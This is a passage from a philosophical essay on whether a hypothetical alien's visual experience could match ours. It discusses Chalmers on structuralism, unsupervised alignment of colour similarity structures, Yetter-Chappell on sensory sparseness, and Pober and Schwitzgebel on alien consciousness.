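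The main objection to structuralism is that two experiences could have the same structural description but feel different. Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, illustrates this with three coordinates for colour. If they stand for redness, blueness and brightness, in that order, a pure bright red is (1, 0, 1). If the first two are swapped, the same numbers describe a pure bright blue. Specifying which coordinate stands for redness would help only someone who already knew what redness was like. Chalmers also uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who lives in a black-and-white room. She could learn every structural fact about the experience of seeing a rose and still not know what it was like.

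Structure may also be too easy to find, which is known as Newman's problem. If any way of assigning numbers to experiences counts as a dimension, we can number the alien's experiences so that the distances between them match ours, as long as it has as many experiences as we do. To avoid this, a structuralist has to say which relations count, perhaps only the similarities that the alien notices. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that the problem disappears if we define the structure of experience carefully.

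Mary's case is good evidence that we could know the structure of the alien's experience without knowing what the experience is like. It is weaker evidence that two creatures with the same structure could have different experiences. An asymmetrical structure might determine what an experience is like even if nobody could work this out from a description of the structure, just as gold must have the atomic number 79 though nobody could discover this by reflection alone. Chalmers rejects structuralism as a complete account of experience, but still thinks that studying structure should be a central part of the science of consciousness.

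### Matching colours without labels

Most comparisons of structure assume that a red sample produces corresponding states in two people. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested, without this assumption, whether people's colour experiences match. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge how similar pairs drawn from 93 colours looked. Each person judged only some of the pairs, so the researchers combined the answers within groups.

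A program then matched one group's 93 colours with another's, using only the distances between colours within each group. When both groups had typical colour vision, it matched 51 per cent of the colours correctly on average, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The correct colour was among the five best candidates 94 per cent of the time. The program could not match the structure for colour-blind people with the one for people with typical vision.

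Two similarity structures can be correlated even when aligning them without labels fails to match most of their colours. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports a correlation of 0.57 between the similarity structures of colour-blind people and people with typical colour vision, but only 7.53 per cent of the colours matched without labels.

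This method suits the alien because it doesn't assume which of the alien's experiences correspond to ours. However, it needs stimuli that have no symmetries. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) explains that a match based only on distances inherits any symmetry among the stimuli. The four patterns have a symmetry in the edge-like code, where 1100 and 0011 can change places. If we add 1101, which is 1 away from 1100 but about 2.24 away from 0011, no exchange of patterns preserves all the distances. In tests on 93 representations from trained models, a change to the experimental design cut the rate of catastrophic matching failures from 75 to 2 per cent.

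Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They also warn that similarity judgements may reflect knowledge as well as experience. Blind people's judgements about colours rely on knowledge alone. Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that language models can produce similarity structures that match those of typical observers, but this doesn't imply that the models experience colours. A match between the alien's judgements and ours would therefore be better evidence of similar experience if we already had reason to think that the alien was conscious.

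### Whether edges show up in experience

When people look at the step, they see a cat and a stone surface, not the responses of their edge detectors. The difference between the alien's primitives and ours might never be experienced, just as Marr's zero-crossings aren't.

In *Low-Res Consciousness*, the philosopher Helen Yetter-Chappell gives another reason not to infer experience directly from physiology. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, but people with one eye closed don't experience a hole in the scene. An alien scientist who knew only how the eye was built might wrongly expect them to.

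*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) proposes that a structure in the brain is a plausible counterpart to the structure of experience only if later processing uses the relations within it. If later stages of the alien's brain used blob pairs to locate surfaces but ignored the distances between early states, those distances would probably not appear in its experience. They would be more plausible counterparts if the alien relied on them to judge which patterns looked alike.

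Early features might also be building blocks of experience. Yetter-Chappell suggests that experience may be built from lines, curves, edges and contrasts rather than from separate points like the pixels on a screen. In the Kanizsa figure, shapes with pieces missing are placed so that people see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn. If our experience is built partly from edges, the alien's might be built partly from spots particular distances apart.

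*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes the organisation of parts within a single experience as a kind of structure in its own right. The human and the alien could agree about which scenes looked alike but experience the parts of a scene as organised differently. One might experience the cat's back as a single curve, and the other as many spots in certain relations to each other. Similarity judgements about whole scenes might not reveal this difference, so we would also have to ask which parts of a scene each creature saw as belonging together.

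### Spots in no particular order

The alien's experience might also leave out details that ours always includes. Yetter-Chappell distinguishes two ways this can happen. In representational sparseness, the experience has a definite appearance but leaves open some detail of what it represents. For example, a blurred row of letters leaves open exactly where the letters are, although a printer could reproduce the blur precisely. In sensory sparseness, the experience itself lacks a detail.

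Her main example is colour at the edge of the visual field. When she attends to a lavender water bottle there, it seems light, coloured and clearly not red, but not any specific colour. The edge of the retina has far fewer cones than the centre, and later stages of vision average their signals. Because this physiology fits how the experience seems, she concludes that the experience itself leaves the exact colour open.

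Yetter-Chappell then argues that if an experience can leave a detail open to some degree, another creature's experience could leave it open to a greater degree, because any limit would be arbitrary. She calls this principle More of the Same. Berkeley thought it impossible to imagine a triangle that was neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene. Yetter-Chappell thinks a different kind of mind could do it if straight lines were basic parts of its experience, because it could experience three straight lines meeting without the corners having exact positions.

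An alien with only pooled counts might see 1101 as three bright spots with a gap nearer one end, but neither end in particular. Similarly, when humans hear two sounds between about 2 and 20 milliseconds apart, they can tell that the sounds were not simultaneous but not which came first. Yetter-Chappell tentatively suggests that their order is indeterminate in the experience itself.

However, the alien's inability to distinguish 1101 from 1011 would not prove that its experience was sparse. Its brain might fill in an order, so that both patterns always looked like 1101, much as our brains fill in the blind spot. We would have better evidence of sparseness if the alien told us the gap seemed to be at neither end and we found no sign that its brain had filled in an order. The principle of More of the Same is also less secure than the water bottle example, because some limits might not be arbitrary.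 If an experience left every location completely open, it might no longer count as seeing.

In other respects, our experience might be sparser than the alien's. To an alien that sees repeated distances at a glance, a velm and a row that is almost a velm might look as different as a circle and a square do to us.

### Having any experience at all

So far we have assumed that the alien has experiences. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, distinguish having humanlike experience from having experience of any kind. They accept that humanlike consciousness might require biology very similar to ours, as Cao's argument about replacing neurons suggests. But that requirement wouldn't show that differently built creatures have no experience.

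Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that some alien species are probably conscious. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so even if only one galaxy in a billion ever produced a technological civilisation, there would be a thousand of them. Their members would pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate. Their chemistry would probably differ from ours. For example, they might use sulphuric acid where life on Earth uses water. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it would be suspiciously lucky if only the species with our chemistry were conscious. They compare this reasoning to the Copernican principle in astronomy, the assumption that the Earth has no special position in the universe unless evidence shows otherwise.

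The appeal to luck is not entirely convincing. Anyone who wonders how common consciousness is must already be conscious, so we would find ourselves among the conscious species however rare they were. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue more convincingly that any division between conscious and unconscious species should correspond to an important difference in what the creatures can do. The blob-pair alien can still recognise a cat, remember it the next day and form beliefs about it, so its starting from blob pairs gives us no reason to think that it sees the cat without conscious experience.
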